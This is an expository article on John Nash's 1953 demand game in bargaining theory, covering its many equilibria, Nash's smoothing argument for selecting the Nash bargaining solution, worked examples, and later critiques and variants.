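# John Nash's 1953 demand game: the rules, the many equilibria and the smoothing argument

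## The rules of the demand game and why every efficient split is an equilibrium

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two people each demand something from a deal without seeing the other's demand. If one deal can satisfy both demands, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise there is no deal. The American mathematician John Nash published the game in 1953 as part of a theory of what two rational bargainers can each expect to get.

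In the simplest version, Ann and Ben may share $100 if they can agree on how to split it. Each writes an amount on a slip of paper. If the two amounts total $100 or less, each takes home the amount he or she wrote. If they total more than $100, both get nothing. Demands of $60 and $40 would therefore be met, while $60 and $50 would leave both with nothing, even though each would have preferred almost any deal.

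*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that for years economists tended to explain how bargainers split the gains by a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, thought that psychological traits outside the model would decide the split. Nash instead assumed fully rational players and looked for an answer in their preferences alone, including their preferences about risk. The demand game by itself doesn't give a single answer, because it has too many equilibria.

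### Utility, feasible pairs and equilibrium

Nash stated the game in utilities instead of dollars. A utility is a number measuring how much a player values an outcome, scaled so that the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) gives the example of a Mr. Smith who will get either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. His utility for the toss is halfway between his utilities for the two cars. The unit and zero of each player's scale are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask whether a utility of 5 for Ann is more than 4 for Ben.

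The feasible set, written S, contains all pairs of utilities the two players can reach by agreeing, including by agreeing to a lottery. If Ann and Ben can agree on either of two deals, they can also agree to choose between them by tossing a coin weighted as they choose. S therefore contains every point on the straight line between the two deals, which makes it convex. The efficient frontier is the part of S where neither player can gain without the other losing. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the players receive if their demands are incompatible. In 1950 Nash set this point at (0, 0), which he could do because the zero of each player's utility scale is arbitrary.

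In the $100 example, suppose for now that Ann and Ben each value money in proportion to its amount, so dollars can serve as utilities. Then S is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), and the frontier is its sloping side, where the two amounts add up to 100.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. When Ann considers a different demand, she treats Ben's as fixed.

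### The four stages of the 1953 model

The demand game is one part of a larger model. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the earlier theory to situations in which the players can threaten each other. Nash (1950) had announced two separate routes to a solution in an earlier version with the same title, issued by the RAND Corporation as paper P-172. One starts from axioms, which are general properties that any solution ought to have. The other models the negotiation itself as a noncooperative game, in which each player chooses alone.

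That negotiation has four stages, which Sechiyama, in *On the Nash Solution*, lays out as follows:

1. Each player chooses a threat, the strategy he or she must carry out if they reach no agreement.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. Each player, independently, names a demand.
4. If the demands are compatible, the players receive what they demanded. If not, they carry out the threats and receive whatever results.

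Sechiyama's example is two rival owners of mineral springs. They could earn more by restricting output together than they do by competing, and each one's threat is the quantity of water he will put on the market if the talks fail.

Nobody decides anything in stages two and four, so Nash described the whole as a game of two moves: threats first, then demands. By the time of the second move both players know the threats, and the threats fix the disagreement point. The third and fourth stages can therefore stand alone as a game with a known disagreement point, and this is the demand game. (How rational players pick their threats is a separate problem, which Nash solved by working backwards from the demand game.)

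The demand game leaves out the haggling, stalling and bluffing of real negotiations. Binmore and colleagues quote Nash's remark that no formal game can include every bargaining device, and that the modeller has to restrict the process while leaving each side able to use all the essential strengths of its position. The demand game restricts the process drastically, since a player can only ask for an amount and refuse to take less.

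### The payoff rule

Write x₁ for Ann's demand, x₂ for Ben's, and (d₁, d₂) for the disagreement point. Player i, who may be either of them, receives

xᵢ if (x₁, x₂) is in S, and dᵢ if (x₁, x₂) is not in S.

Sechiyama writes the same rule in one line with a switch g, which equals 1 when the demands are feasible and 0 when they are not. The payoff to player i is then

xᵢ·g + dᵢ·(1 − g),

or simply xᵢ·g once the disagreement point is (0, 0).

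Under this rule, players with compatible demands receive only what they demanded, and any unclaimed money is lost. If Ann writes 20 and Ben writes 30, they get $20 and $30, and the other $50 disappears. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, call this a strange outcome for successful bargaining. They prefer a rule under which the players share the whole sum in proportion to their demands, which here would give Ann $40 and Ben $60. Their complaint about realism is fair, but Nash's rule keeps the mathematics simple because Ben's demand affects Ann's payoff only by determining whether there is a deal.

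### Why every efficient split is an equilibrium

Suppose Ann demands a and Ben demands b, where (a, b) is any pair on the efficient frontier with a and b both greater than zero. The pair is feasible, so they receive a and b. Now we hold Ben's demand at b and consider Ann's other possible demands.

- She could demand more than a. Because (a, b) is efficient, no feasible pair gives her more than a while still giving Ben b. The new demands are incompatible, the deal collapses, and she gets 0 where she had a.
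- She could demand less than a. Then she receives at most her new, smaller demand.

She loses either way, and the same argument shows that Ben loses by any change to his demand, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium. Since (a, b) was an arbitrary point on the frontier, every efficient split at which both players gain is an equilibrium.

When Ann and Ben split $100, (50, 50) is an equilibrium. If Ann asks for $51, the total is $101 and she gets nothing; if she asks for $49, she gets $49. The same is true for Ben. The split (90, 10) is also an equilibrium, though it looks much less reasonable. Ben would like more than $10, but given Ann's demand of $90, he gets nothing if he asks for $11 and less than $10 if he asks for less. Ann can't gain by changing her demand either.

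The two ends of the frontier are also equilibria, but only weak ones. At (100, 0) Ben gets nothing whatever he demands, so changing his demand would neither help nor hurt him. Demands that total less than 100 are never in equilibrium, because either player could ask for more and get it, as each could by asking for 60 at (40, 40).

If Ann and Ben must write whole cents, there are 10,001 equilibria in which they reach a deal. If they may write any number, there is a continuum. Anbarci, Rong and Roy call this multiplicity a "sweeping problem" in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*. It can also keep the players from reaching a deal. Suppose Ann is thinking of the equilibrium (90, 10) and Ben of (50, 50). She writes 90 and he writes 50. Their demands total more than 100, so they get nothing, even though each demand is part of an equilibrium.

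Ann and Ben may both think of 50–50, but expecting them to do so is an extra assumption. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that economists often pick the even split out of the continuum of equilibria because it is symmetric and stands out. The assumption helps only when the two players are in the same position. It offers little guidance when they have different tastes or are dividing something other than money.

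### Equilibria with no deal, and equilibria in random demands

In some equilibria, the players reach no agreement. Suppose Ann and Ben both demand 100. Neither gets anything, and neither can do better by changing only their own demand. If Ben demands 100, Ann can get a deal only by demanding 0, which also gives her nothing. The same is true for Ben, so (100, 100) is an equilibrium. Anbarci and colleagues call it the "chilling-effect" equilibrium, after the labour relations term for a process that discourages both sides from making concessions.

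Demands of (90, 90) also produce no deal, but they are not an equilibrium, because Ann could cut her demand to 10 and get $10 instead of nothing. Ben could do the same. A failed negotiation is an equilibrium of the demand game only if neither player could gain by demanding less.

There are also equilibria in mixed strategies, in which the players choose their demands at random with fixed probabilities. Rasmusen mentions one in which both players mix between 30 and 70. Under Nash's payoff rule the probabilities are easy to find. A demand of 30 is always safe for Ann, since Ben never asks for more than 70, and it earns her $30. A demand of 70 succeeds only when Ben asks for 30. She will randomise only if the two demands are equally good, so the probability that Ben asks for 30 must satisfy

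70 × (probability) = 30,

which gives 3/7. The same goes for Ann's own probabilities. Both players then ask for 70 in 16 cases out of 49, about a third of the time, and the deal fails. In 9 cases out of 49 both ask for 30 and $40 is lost. Each player expects $30 on average, so between them they waste $40 of the $100.

Other numbers would work in place of 30 and 70. Connell and Rasmusen also work out equilibria in which the demands range over a whole interval. For a sum of 1 and a lowest demand a (below one half), each player asks for exactly a with probability a/(1 − a), and otherwise for some larger amount p up to 1 − a, with probability density a/(1 − p)². Each player's expected payoff is a, which a player could also secure by always demanding a. So random demands add infinitely many inefficient equilibria to the infinitely many efficient ones.

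### The jump at the frontier

The game has many equilibria because payoffs drop suddenly to zero at the edge of the feasible set. If Ben demands $50, Ann's payoff rises dollar for dollar with her own demand until she asks for $50, and falls to zero if she asks for a cent more. If Ben demands $10, the drop comes just past $90 instead. Whatever Ben demands, Ann does best by demanding exactly what is left.

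Ann's best reply to x₂ is x₁ = 100 − x₂, as long as Ben leaves her anything. Ben's best reply to x₁ is x₂ = 100 − x₁. These are the same equation, so the two best-reply curves coincide along the whole frontier. Equilibria are the points where the curves meet, so every point on the frontier is an equilibrium. In many other games the curves differ and cross at only one or a few points.

The jump also means that a player who has $90 coming is no more careful about wrecking the deal than a player who has $10 coming, though the difference would matter in most real negotiations. The first cent past the frontier ends the deal with certainty, and neither player would give up their share for a chance at one more cent. Rasmusen's own model has no such jump. The players choose how tough to be, and toughness gradually raises the chance of breakdown. The player with the larger share then has more to lose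 from being a little tougher, so unequal shares between otherwise identical players don't last, and an even split is the only equilibrium.

Nash wrote that the demand game will generally have "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). To address this problem, he studied a smoothed game, in which the probability of agreement falls continuously near the frontier.

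### The split Nash wanted to single out

Nash had already derived a particular split, the Nash bargaining solution, from a short list of axioms in his 1950 article. It is the feasible pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) that maximizes the Nash product, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), which multiplies the two players' gains over the disagreement point (d₁, d₂). For Ann and Ben's $100, the solution is (50, 50), where the product is 50 × 50 = 2,500, compared with 2,400 at (60, 40) and 900 at (90, 10).

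The Nash product multiplies utilities rather than adding them because the units of utility are arbitrary. If someone doubles all of Ann's utilities, every Nash product doubles, so the same deal still has the largest product. If utilities were added instead, doubling Ann's would shift the choice toward deals that favour her.

Nash illustrated the solution with a barter between Bill and Jack, who own a few small goods, value them differently and have no money. By his table of utilities, the solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. If Jack kept the knife, they would be 6 and 7, with a product of 42. All three trades are efficient, so by the proof above each is an equilibrium of the corresponding demand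 game.

Attitudes to risk can produce unequal shares even of plain money. Let Ann and Ben divide one dollar, with a share x for Ann and 1 − x for Ben. Ann is risk-neutral: her utility is x, and she values a coin toss for the dollar at exactly 50 cents. Ben is risk-averse, with utility √(1 − x). The same coin toss has a utility of 1/2 to him, which he could also get from 25 cents for certain. With nothing for either of them if they disagree, the Nash product is

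x·√(1 − x).

The derivative of the product x√(1 − x) is √(1 − x) − x/(2√(1 − x)). Setting this to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3. Ann gets about 67 cents and Ben about 33. The product is about 0.385 at this split, compared with 0.354 at the even split.

Ben does worse because he is more afraid of losing the deal. Anbarci and colleagues describe this using an idea from Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, who measured a player's "boldness" by the largest risk of losing everything that the player would accept for a small extra gain. At the even split, Ann would accept a risk of about 2% for one more cent, and Ben only about 1%. When Ann gets two thirds and Ben one third, both would accept a risk of about 1.5%, and this split is the Nash bargaining solution because the two are equally bold there.

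The players' attitudes to risk don't affect which efficient splits are equilibria of the demand game. If Ann and Ben divide the dollar evenly, their demands in utilities are 0.5 and about 0.707. Either player would lose the deal by asking for more and get less by asking for less, so the even split is an equilibrium. So are two thirds to one third and 90 cents to 10, for the same reason. If Ben becomes still more risk-averse, so that his utility is the fourth root of his share instead of the square root, the Nash bargaining solution gives Ann 80 cents, but the same efficient splits are equilibria.

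## How Nash smoothed the boundary to select one split

The smoothed game keeps the players, the simultaneous demands and the disagreement point of the demand game, and changes only the test of compatibility. Nash replaced the all-or-nothing switch with an agreement function h, which gives the probability that the players receive what they ask for. It equals 1 for every pair of demands in the feasible set S. Outside S it stays positive but falls quickly toward 0. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), player i's expected payoff is

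xᵢ·h(x₁, x₂).

If Ann asks for $60 and Ben for $41, and h is 0.5 at that pair, Ann expects $30 and Ben $20.50.

Nash planned to find the equilibria of this game, make the blur narrower and narrower, and see where they end up. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) records a Nobel seminar at which the game theorist Eric van Damme explained the argument. By his account, Nash read h as the probability that the demands are compatible, given some uncertainty about the information in the game or about the utility scales. For Ann and Ben, we can imagine a pot that holds at least $100 and maybe a little more, which nobody will count until both slips are in. The pot will certainly cover demands that total $100, but it might not cover demands that total $102. Both players know the odds, so they work with the same h.

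h has to fall rapidly because demands have no upper limit. If it dropped to one in a thousand and stayed there, Ann could demand a million dollars and expect $1,000, far more than she could get from any sensible deal.

### Why the Nash product appears

Consider the function x₁x₂h(x₁, x₂), which is the product of the two demands weighted by the chance of getting them. Suppose it is largest at the pair (a, b). Neither a nor b can be zero, since the function would then be zero too. Now hold Ben's demand at b. For any other demand x₁ that Ann might make,

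x₁·b·h(x₁, b) ≤ a·b·h(a, b),

because (a, b) is the maximizer. Ben's demand b is on both sides, and cancelling it leaves

x₁·h(x₁, b) ≤ a·h(a, b).

The left side is Ann's expected payoff from demanding x₁, and the right side is her expected payoff from demanding a. So a is a best reply to b. Cancelling a in the same way shows that b is a best reply to a, so (a, b) is an equilibrium of the smoothed game.

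Ann cares only about x₁h. Multiplying it by Ben's demand, x₂, doesn't change how she ranks her own demands, because she can't change x₂. The same is true for Ben, so the function x₁x₂h ranks both players' options, even though neither player is trying to maximize it.

### Where this equilibrium goes as the blur shrinks

Let N be the largest Nash product in S, reached at the Nash bargaining solution. Since h is 1 there, x₁x₂h equals N, so the maximum of x₁x₂h, at (a, b), is at least N. Since h is never more than 1, the product ab is also at least N.

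The pair (a, b) must also lie close to S, because x₁x₂h is tiny farther out. So as the blur shrinks, (a, b) can only approach a point of S whose product is at least N. There is only one such point, because if two different points of S both had the product N, the point halfway between them would also be in S and would have a larger product. Therefore (a, b) tends to the Nash bargaining solution.

When Ann and Ben divide $100, N is 2,500. If Ann demanded $60 at the maximum, Ben would have to demand at least $41.67 for the product to reach 2,500, and their demands would total at least $101.67. Once h is negligible at that total, Ann cannot be demanding $60 at the maximum. Narrowing the blur further rules out $55, and then $51.

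This proof doesn't depend on the shape of h, which could have corners or bumps. But it establishes only one equilibrium of the smoothed game, and there may be others.

### What each player weighs at the margin

If h is differentiable, calculus gives a condition that every equilibrium with a positive chance of agreement must meet. When Ann raises her demand slightly, her expected payoff x₁h changes at the rate h + x₁·∂h/∂x₁. At an equilibrium this rate must be zero, or she could gain by moving one way or the other. The same goes for Ben:

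h + x₁·∂h/∂x₁ = 0 and h + x₂·∂h/∂x₂ = 0.

The first term is the gain from asking for one more unit, which she receives with probability h. The second is the expected loss from making agreement a little less likely with each extra unit, since she loses her whole demand x₁ if the deal fails.

In the $100 example, suppose h depends only on the total demanded, so an extra cent from either player adds the same risk. Suppose also that when Ann demands about $90 and Ben about $10, that cent raises the chance of failure by 0.05 percentage points. Each player would gain about one cent by asking for it, but Ann's expected loss would be 0.05% of $90, or 4.5 cents, and Ben's would be 0.05% of $10, or half a cent. Ben should therefore ask for more and Ann for less. The expected loss from an extra cent is the same for both players only when their demands are equal. Rasmusen's model of toughness uses the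 same comparison.

In general the two conditions together give x₁·∂h/∂x₁ = x₂·∂h/∂x₂, or

(∂h/∂x₁)/(∂h/∂x₂) = x₂/x₁.

The left side of the equilibrium condition is minus the slope of a contour of h, which joins demand pairs with the same chance of agreement. The right side is minus the slope of a contour of the Nash product, x₁x₂. At an equilibrium the slopes are equal, so the two contours are tangent. If the blur is narrow and the contours of h follow the frontier, the point of tangency is close to the Nash bargaining solution, where a contour of the Nash product just touches S.

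### A worked example with a smooth fall

Let Ann and Ben divide a pie of size 1, with utility equal to the share, and write s for the total of their demands. Let h be 1 when s is at most 1, and

h = exp(−(s − 1)²/ε) when s > 1.

The small positive number ε sets the width of the blur. With ε = 0.01, the chance of agreement is 37% when the demands total 1.1 and about 2% when they total 1.2.

As in the original game, a total below 1 can't be an equilibrium. Here a total of exactly 1 can't be one either. The curve starts out flat, so the first sliver beyond the frontier adds almost no risk, and both players will ask for it. Past the frontier, ∂h/∂x₁ and ∂h/∂x₂ both equal −2(s − 1)h/ε, and the first-order conditions become

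2x₁(s − 1) = ε and 2x₂(s − 1) = ε.

Therefore x₁ = x₂ = s/2. Substituting this gives s(s − 1) = ε, which has one positive solution, so the smoothed game has exactly one equilibrium for each ε.

| ε | Each player's demand | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.809 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50005 | 0.9999 |

With a wide blur both players overreach and often get nothing. As ε falls, they approach an even split and an almost certain deal.

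The split is even in this example because Ann and Ben are alike. Duman and Trockel use the same kind of function for other feasible sets. They measure how far a pair of demands lies outside S by the factor γ by which S would have to expand to reach it. For the pie, γ is s. In equilibrium the players demand γ times their utilities at the Nash bargaining solution, where γ(γ − 1) = ε. In the earlier case of a risk-neutral Ann and a risk-averse Ben, those utilities are 0.667 and 0.577, so at ε = 0.01 they demand 0.673 and 0.583. The smoothing therefore leads to two thirds for Ann and one third for Ben, as Nash wanted, rather than an even split.

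### A straight-line fall selects nothing

Now replace the curve with a straight line. Let h fall from 1 at s = 1 to 0 at s = 1 + ε:

h = 1 − (s − 1)/ε for s between 1 and 1 + ε.

(This function reaches 0, while Nash's stay positive. A thin enough tail of positive probability would fix that without affecting the splits below.)

Suppose the players demand an efficient split, with a for Ann and 1 − a for Ben. If Ann asks for t more, she expects

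(a + t)(1 − t/ε).

At t = 0, Ann's expected payoff changes at the rate 1 − a/ε, which is zero or negative when a is at least ε, and the rate falls as t grows. So Ann has no reason to ask for more. She has no reason to ask for less either, because her current demand is certain to succeed. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so every efficient split that gives both players at least ε is an equilibrium.

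With ε = 0.01 and a split of 0.90 to 0.10, Ben could ask for 0.101 and get it with probability 0.9. His expected payoff would be 0.0909, less than the 0.10 he already has. Making ε smaller only adds equilibria with even more lopsided splits. In the limit, every efficient split that gives both players something is an equilibrium, as in the original game.

The 90–10 split remains an equilibrium because of the corner at s = 1. With the smooth curve, each player pushes past the frontier until the gain from demanding more balances the expected loss, and these can't balance for both players at 90–10. With the corner, the risk per extra cent jumps from nothing to a level that deters both players. Ann would lose far more than Ben by going further, but Ben would lose enough to stay put. Rounding off the corner over a hundredth of a cent would make the even split the only equilibrium with any chance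 of a deal.

### What "necessary limit" means

The straight line shows that not all equilibria of all smoothed games tend to the Nash bargaining solution. Nash made the weaker claim that this solution is the "unique necessary limit" of the equilibrium points, as van Damme put it at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues record.

A split is a necessary limit if the smoothed games have equilibria that tend to it under every admissible h, however the blur shrinks. The Nash bargaining solution is a necessary limit because the maximizer of x₁x₂h is always an equilibrium and always tends to that solution. This holds for the straight line too, which has an equilibrium at 50–50 among many others.

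The 90–10 split is a limit of equilibria when the smoothing function is a straight line, but not when it is exponential, because the only equilibrium then tends to 50–50. Failing under one function is enough to rule a split out. The exponential function leads only to the Nash bargaining solution, so it rules out every other split.

Nash's result depends on requiring an equilibrium to be stable against every perturbation in a certain class. Van Damme contrasted this with Reinhard Selten's later concept of perfect equilibrium, which requires stability against at least one perturbation in which players make small mistakes. If Nash had required stability for only one h, the 90–10 split would have passed as well.

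### Van Damme's two theorems

Nash presented the smoothing argument informally, as Van Essen (2014) points out in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*. Several people after Nash wrote it out with full proofs. Duman and Trockel restate the version in van Damme's 1987 book, which stays close to Nash's.

Van Damme requires h to be continuous, equal to 1 on S and positive everywhere. For a given small number δ, both h and x₁x₂h must be below δ at every point farther than δ from S, so the blur shrinks as δ goes to 0. Van Damme proves that, for any such functions, some equilibria tend to the Nash bargaining solution. A second theorem states that, with the exponential function, the smoothed game has a single equilibrium for each ε, and this equilibrium tends to the same solution. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore the only necessary limit.

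Each condition has a job in the proofs:

- Continuity removes the jump in payoffs, and it also helps guarantee that x₁x₂h has a maximum.
- The bound on x₁x₂h keeps that maximum close to S. A bound on h alone would not, because of demands like Ann's million dollars.
- Positivity gets rid of the equilibria with no deal, such as the one where both players demand the whole $100. If h is positive everywhere, any positive demand has some chance, so no equilibrium can leave a player with an expected payoff of zero.

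Van Damme's first theorem doesn't require h to be differentiable, so it covers functions with corners. However, it guarantees only that some equilibria converge to the Nash bargaining solution.

### Blurring inside the frontier

Stricter conditions on h allow a stronger conclusion. Binmore and colleagues sketch a proof, and Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) give it in full in *Bargaining and Markets*. They move the uncertainty from outside the frontier to inside it, so demands outside S always fail, and demands inside S but close to the frontier may fail. For example, Ann and Ben might know that the pot holds at most $100 and suspect that it holds a few cents less.

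They also assume that the probability function is differentiable and quasi-concave. Quasi-concave means that for any given probability, the demand pairs with at least that chance of success form a convex set. They show that every equilibrium with a positive chance of agreement tends to the Nash bargaining solution as the blur shrinks.

The proof considers any equilibrium, where the players reach agreement with some probability c. At that point, the contour of the Nash product is tangent to the edge of the set of demand pairs that succeed with probability at least c. Because this set is convex, the point of tangency has the largest product in the set. The set includes every pair that is certain to succeed, so the equilibrium product is at least as large as the best product among those pairs.

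In the $100 example, suppose that demands are certain to succeed if they total $99 or less and certain to fail if they total more than $100. The largest product of two demands that are certain to succeed is 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. In any equilibrium with a chance of agreement, the demands must have at least this product and total no more than $100, so Ann's demand must be between about $43 and $57. If success is uncertain only for totals between $99.99 and $100, her demand must be between about $49.29 and $50.71.

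Differentiability makes the contours tangent. Osborne and Rubinstein show that the result fails without it. When the straight-line fall is moved just inside the frontier, all efficient splits are again limits of equilibria. Quasi-concavity extends the conclusion from the slopes at one point to the whole set. If the contours of h could bend inward, one of them might touch a contour of the Nash product at a point where the product isn't largest, and the comparison with the safe pairs would fail.

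Placing the blur inside S means that only pairs in S can succeed, so no equilibrium with a chance of agreement can have a product above N. But because demands outside S again have no chance of success, the equilibria with no deal return, and the theorem has to exclude them. Osborne and Rubinstein acknowledge that differentiability and quasi-concavity "do not appear to be natural" requirements.

### Smoothing by mistakes

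Van Essen gets a similar result without choosing an h. A buyer and a seller send prices to an intermediary, who reports each price with a random error drawn uniformly between −z and z. They trade if the reported bid is at least the reported asking price. The buyer then pays the reported bid, and the seller receives the reported asking price. Because of the errors, the chance of a deal falls gradually as the players ask for more.

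If z is less than half of what the object is worth to the buyer, there is exactly one equilibrium in which they may trade. Say the object is worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and z is 0.01. The seller asks for about 0.49 and the buyer bids about 0.51. Each leaves a small margin for the intermediary's mistakes, so the sale falls through less than once in a thousand times. As z goes to zero, both prices go to one half, the Nash bargaining solution. Equilibria with no trade remain too.

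## Whether the smoothing argument justifies the selection

Critics of the smoothing argument mostly accept its mathematics but dispute whether it gives Ann and Ben a reason to choose the Nash bargaining solution.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised this doubt in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. They called Nash's argument ingenious and mathematically sound, but added, "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted by Duman and Trockel). Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote a blunter verdict from the same book, "a completely artificial mathematical escape". Ann and Ben are playing a game with a sharp frontier, in which both 50–50 and 90–10 are equilibria. Nash rules out 90–10 by studying a different game, and it isn't obvious why that game should matter to them.

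The best reply is that it is the sharp frontier that is artificial, because real bargainers seldom know exactly how much there is to divide. Van Essen gives the example of online markets, where traders don't know every rounding rule or coding mistake in the software that matches them. If Ann and Ben are similarly unsure about what they are dividing, they are already playing a smoothed game, and the demand game is a simplified description of it.

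This reply works only if the players are somewhat unsure how much there is to divide. If the $100 has been counted out on the table, Ann and Ben have no such uncertainty, and Luce and Raiffa's doubt still applies.

The blur must also have the right shape. Suppose the pot holds $100 plus an unknown extra of up to $1, with every amount equally likely. The chance that the pot covers the demands then falls in a straight line, from 1 when they total $100 to 0 when they total $101. This ordinary kind of uncertainty can leave almost every efficient split as an equilibrium. But suppose the extra is the sum of two independent amounts, each equally likely to be anything up to 50 cents. A very small extra is now unlikely, because both amounts would have to be small. The chance of agreement therefore falls gently at first, which removes the corner at $100, and the players' demands must be equal in any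 equilibrium with a chance of a deal. Van Essen's model of mistaken prices also avoids the corner by combining two uniform errors. So the reply is stronger when the uncertainty has several sources.

### Duman and Trockel's unequal smoothing

Smoothing the game selects the Nash bargaining solution only if it affects both players' payoffs in the same way. Duman and Trockel selected other splits by letting the smoothing affect the two players' payoffs differently.

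An asymmetric Nash solution is the feasible pair that maximizes x₁^α·x₂^(1−α), with the disagreement point at (0, 0). Ann's bargaining weight is α, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1/2, this is the ordinary Nash bargaining solution. When the players divide a pie of size 1 and each player's utility equals their share, Ann gets α and Ben gets 1 − α.

Duman and Trockel gave the players these payoffs in the smoothed game:

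x₁·h^(1/(2α)) and x₂·h^(1/(2(1−α))).

At α = 1/2 both exponents are 1, as in Nash's version. At α = 1/4 the payoffs are x₁h² and x₂h^(2/3), and Nash's proof still works if √x₁·x₂^(3/2)·h replaces x₁x₂h. At the maximum of this new product, Ann's demand maximizes √x₁·h with Ben's demand held fixed, so it also maximizes the square, x₁h², which is her payoff. Similar steps work for Ben.

With the exponential h from the earlier worked example, where s is the total demanded, the first-order conditions are

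4x₁(s − 1) = ε and (4/3)x₂(s − 1) = ε.

So Ben demands three times as much as Ann. At ε = 0.01 Ann demands about 0.252 and Ben about 0.757, and as ε goes to 0 their demands approach 1/4 and 3/4. The same method works for any other α. Duman and Trockel conclude that every efficient split that gives both players something passes the stability test for exactly one α. They argue that the Nash bargaining solution is no more stable than the others, and that earlier proofs favoured it by building symmetry into the perturbations.

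The difficulty is to say what h² and h^(2/3) stand for. A deal pays both players or neither, so Ann's chance of being paid is also Ben's. In the example the numbers differ:

| Total demanded (ε = 0.01) | h | Ann's factor, h² | Ben's factor, h^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

When their demands total 1.10, Ann acts as if the deal has a 14% chance of going through and Ben acts as if it has a 51% chance. They can't both be right if they share the same uncertainty about the frontier.

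Ann and Ben might disagree about the odds, but then the 1-to-3 split comes from their disagreement, which has to persist as ε shrinks to zero. However small ε is, an extra cent must seem three times as dangerous to Ann as to Ben.

Ann's payoff x₁h² ranks her demands in the same order as √x₁·h, and Ben's ranks his in the same order as x₂^(3/2)·h. The payoffs can therefore also be read as the expected payoffs of a risk-averse Ann and a risk-loving Ben who agree that the chance of a deal is h. For two such players, the ordinary Nash bargaining solution also gives Ann a quarter of the pie. But x₁ and x₂ were supposed to be utilities, which already include the players' attitudes to risk, so on this reading Duman and Trockel are applying Nash's solution to different players.

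So shared uncertainty answers Duman and Trockel's objection if h is a real probability. But Nash also described smoothing more abstractly, as a way of comparing the "relative stabilities" of the equilibria. If h is only a mathematical device for testing stability, the exponents need not be equal, and Duman and Trockel are right that the choice of exponents decides the result.

A theorem in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) also requires equal treatment of the players. The paper proposes a solution concept based on penalties for infeasible choices. In a version of the bargaining game where the players' possible demands form a compact, convex set, an equilibrium that survives a restricted class of Nash-style perturbations is also a solution under the penalties if both players have the same penalty function.

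### Nash's own unequal smoothing

Nash came across a similar problem late in his career. In *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008), he modelled cooperation as a repeated game in which each player can accept the other as an agent for both. The players vote at the same time. If only Ann votes to accept, Ben becomes the agent and picks a point on the efficient frontier. If both vote to accept, the vote is void and they probably get another try. If the retries eventually fail, both get nothing.

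Each player has a demand, which controls how readily he or she accepts. If Ben, as agent, has been giving Ann a utility of u and her demand is d₁, she accepts him with probability

A₁/(1 + A₁), where A₁ = exp((u − d₁)/e₁).

The number e₁ sets how gradually she reacts. With e₁ = 0.01, she accepts half the time if Ben gives her exactly what she demands, 73% of the time if he gives her 0.01 more, and less than 1% of the time if he gives her 0.05 less. Ben follows the same kind of rule with his own number, e₂.

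Nash tried this on a problem with a lopsided frontier, where the bargaining solution should have been (1/2, 1/2). To his surprise, the result was unbalanced when e₁ and e₂ differed, and he got (1/2, 1/2) only by setting e₁ = e₂. He defended this choice by suggesting that the uncertainty might come instead from "fuzziness" about where the frontier lies, which would affect both players impartially.

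In the 1953 game, the players make their claims once, and a single function h blurs the test for both. A demand in the 2008 game is more like a threshold for accepting what the other player gives, and each player's reaction has its own blur. The two blurs need not match under the later rules.

The equation e₁ = e₂ has no meaning until someone has matched the two players' utility scales, because if we double all of Ann's utilities, we must also double e₁ to keep her behaviour the same. Nash wrote of "appropriately matching" numbers, and said that they amount to the same number when utility is transferable between the players. The agreement function h avoids this problem because its values are probabilities, which have no units of utility. The 2008 result shows how much the 1953 argument gains from having one uncertainty that both players share, but it doesn't undermine that argument.

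### Noise somewhere other than the frontier

In a 1991 article, Hans Carlsson put the noise in the demands. The players know the frontier but make small errors in stating what they want. If the stated demands leave a remainder, a fixed rule divides it. According to Anbarci and Sun, Carlsson found that the outcome tends to an asymmetric Nash solution as the errors vanish, and that the rule for dividing the remainder determines which one.

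For example, let Ann and Ben divide a pie of size 1, with Ann receiving three quarters of anything left over. If she asks for one more cent and the deal succeeds, she gains only a quarter of a cent, because she would have received the rest anyway. Ben gains three quarters of a cent by asking for one more. The extra cent adds the same risk of failure whoever asks for it, so each player's expected loss is proportional to their demand. For losses to balance gains, Ben's demand must be about three times Ann's. As the errors shrink, Ann's share tends to 1/4 and Ben's to 3/4. In general, a player who receives a larger share of the leftovers has a smaller bargaining weight.

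This is awkward for Nash because an efficient split leaves nothing over, so the rule for leftovers never applies there. Without errors, every efficient split is an equilibrium whether Ann and Ben share the leftovers or lose them. Yet the rule can determine which of these equilibria is selected once errors are introduced.

Van Essen found mistakes in Carlsson's proof. Carlsson confined the players' errors to a fixed range but didn't allow for the different cases this creates in the expected payoffs, and his derivatives are also wrong. Van Essen therefore advises scepticism about the whole analysis. But the comparison of gains and losses above doesn't use Carlsson's formulas, and it works when the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution with no fixed range.

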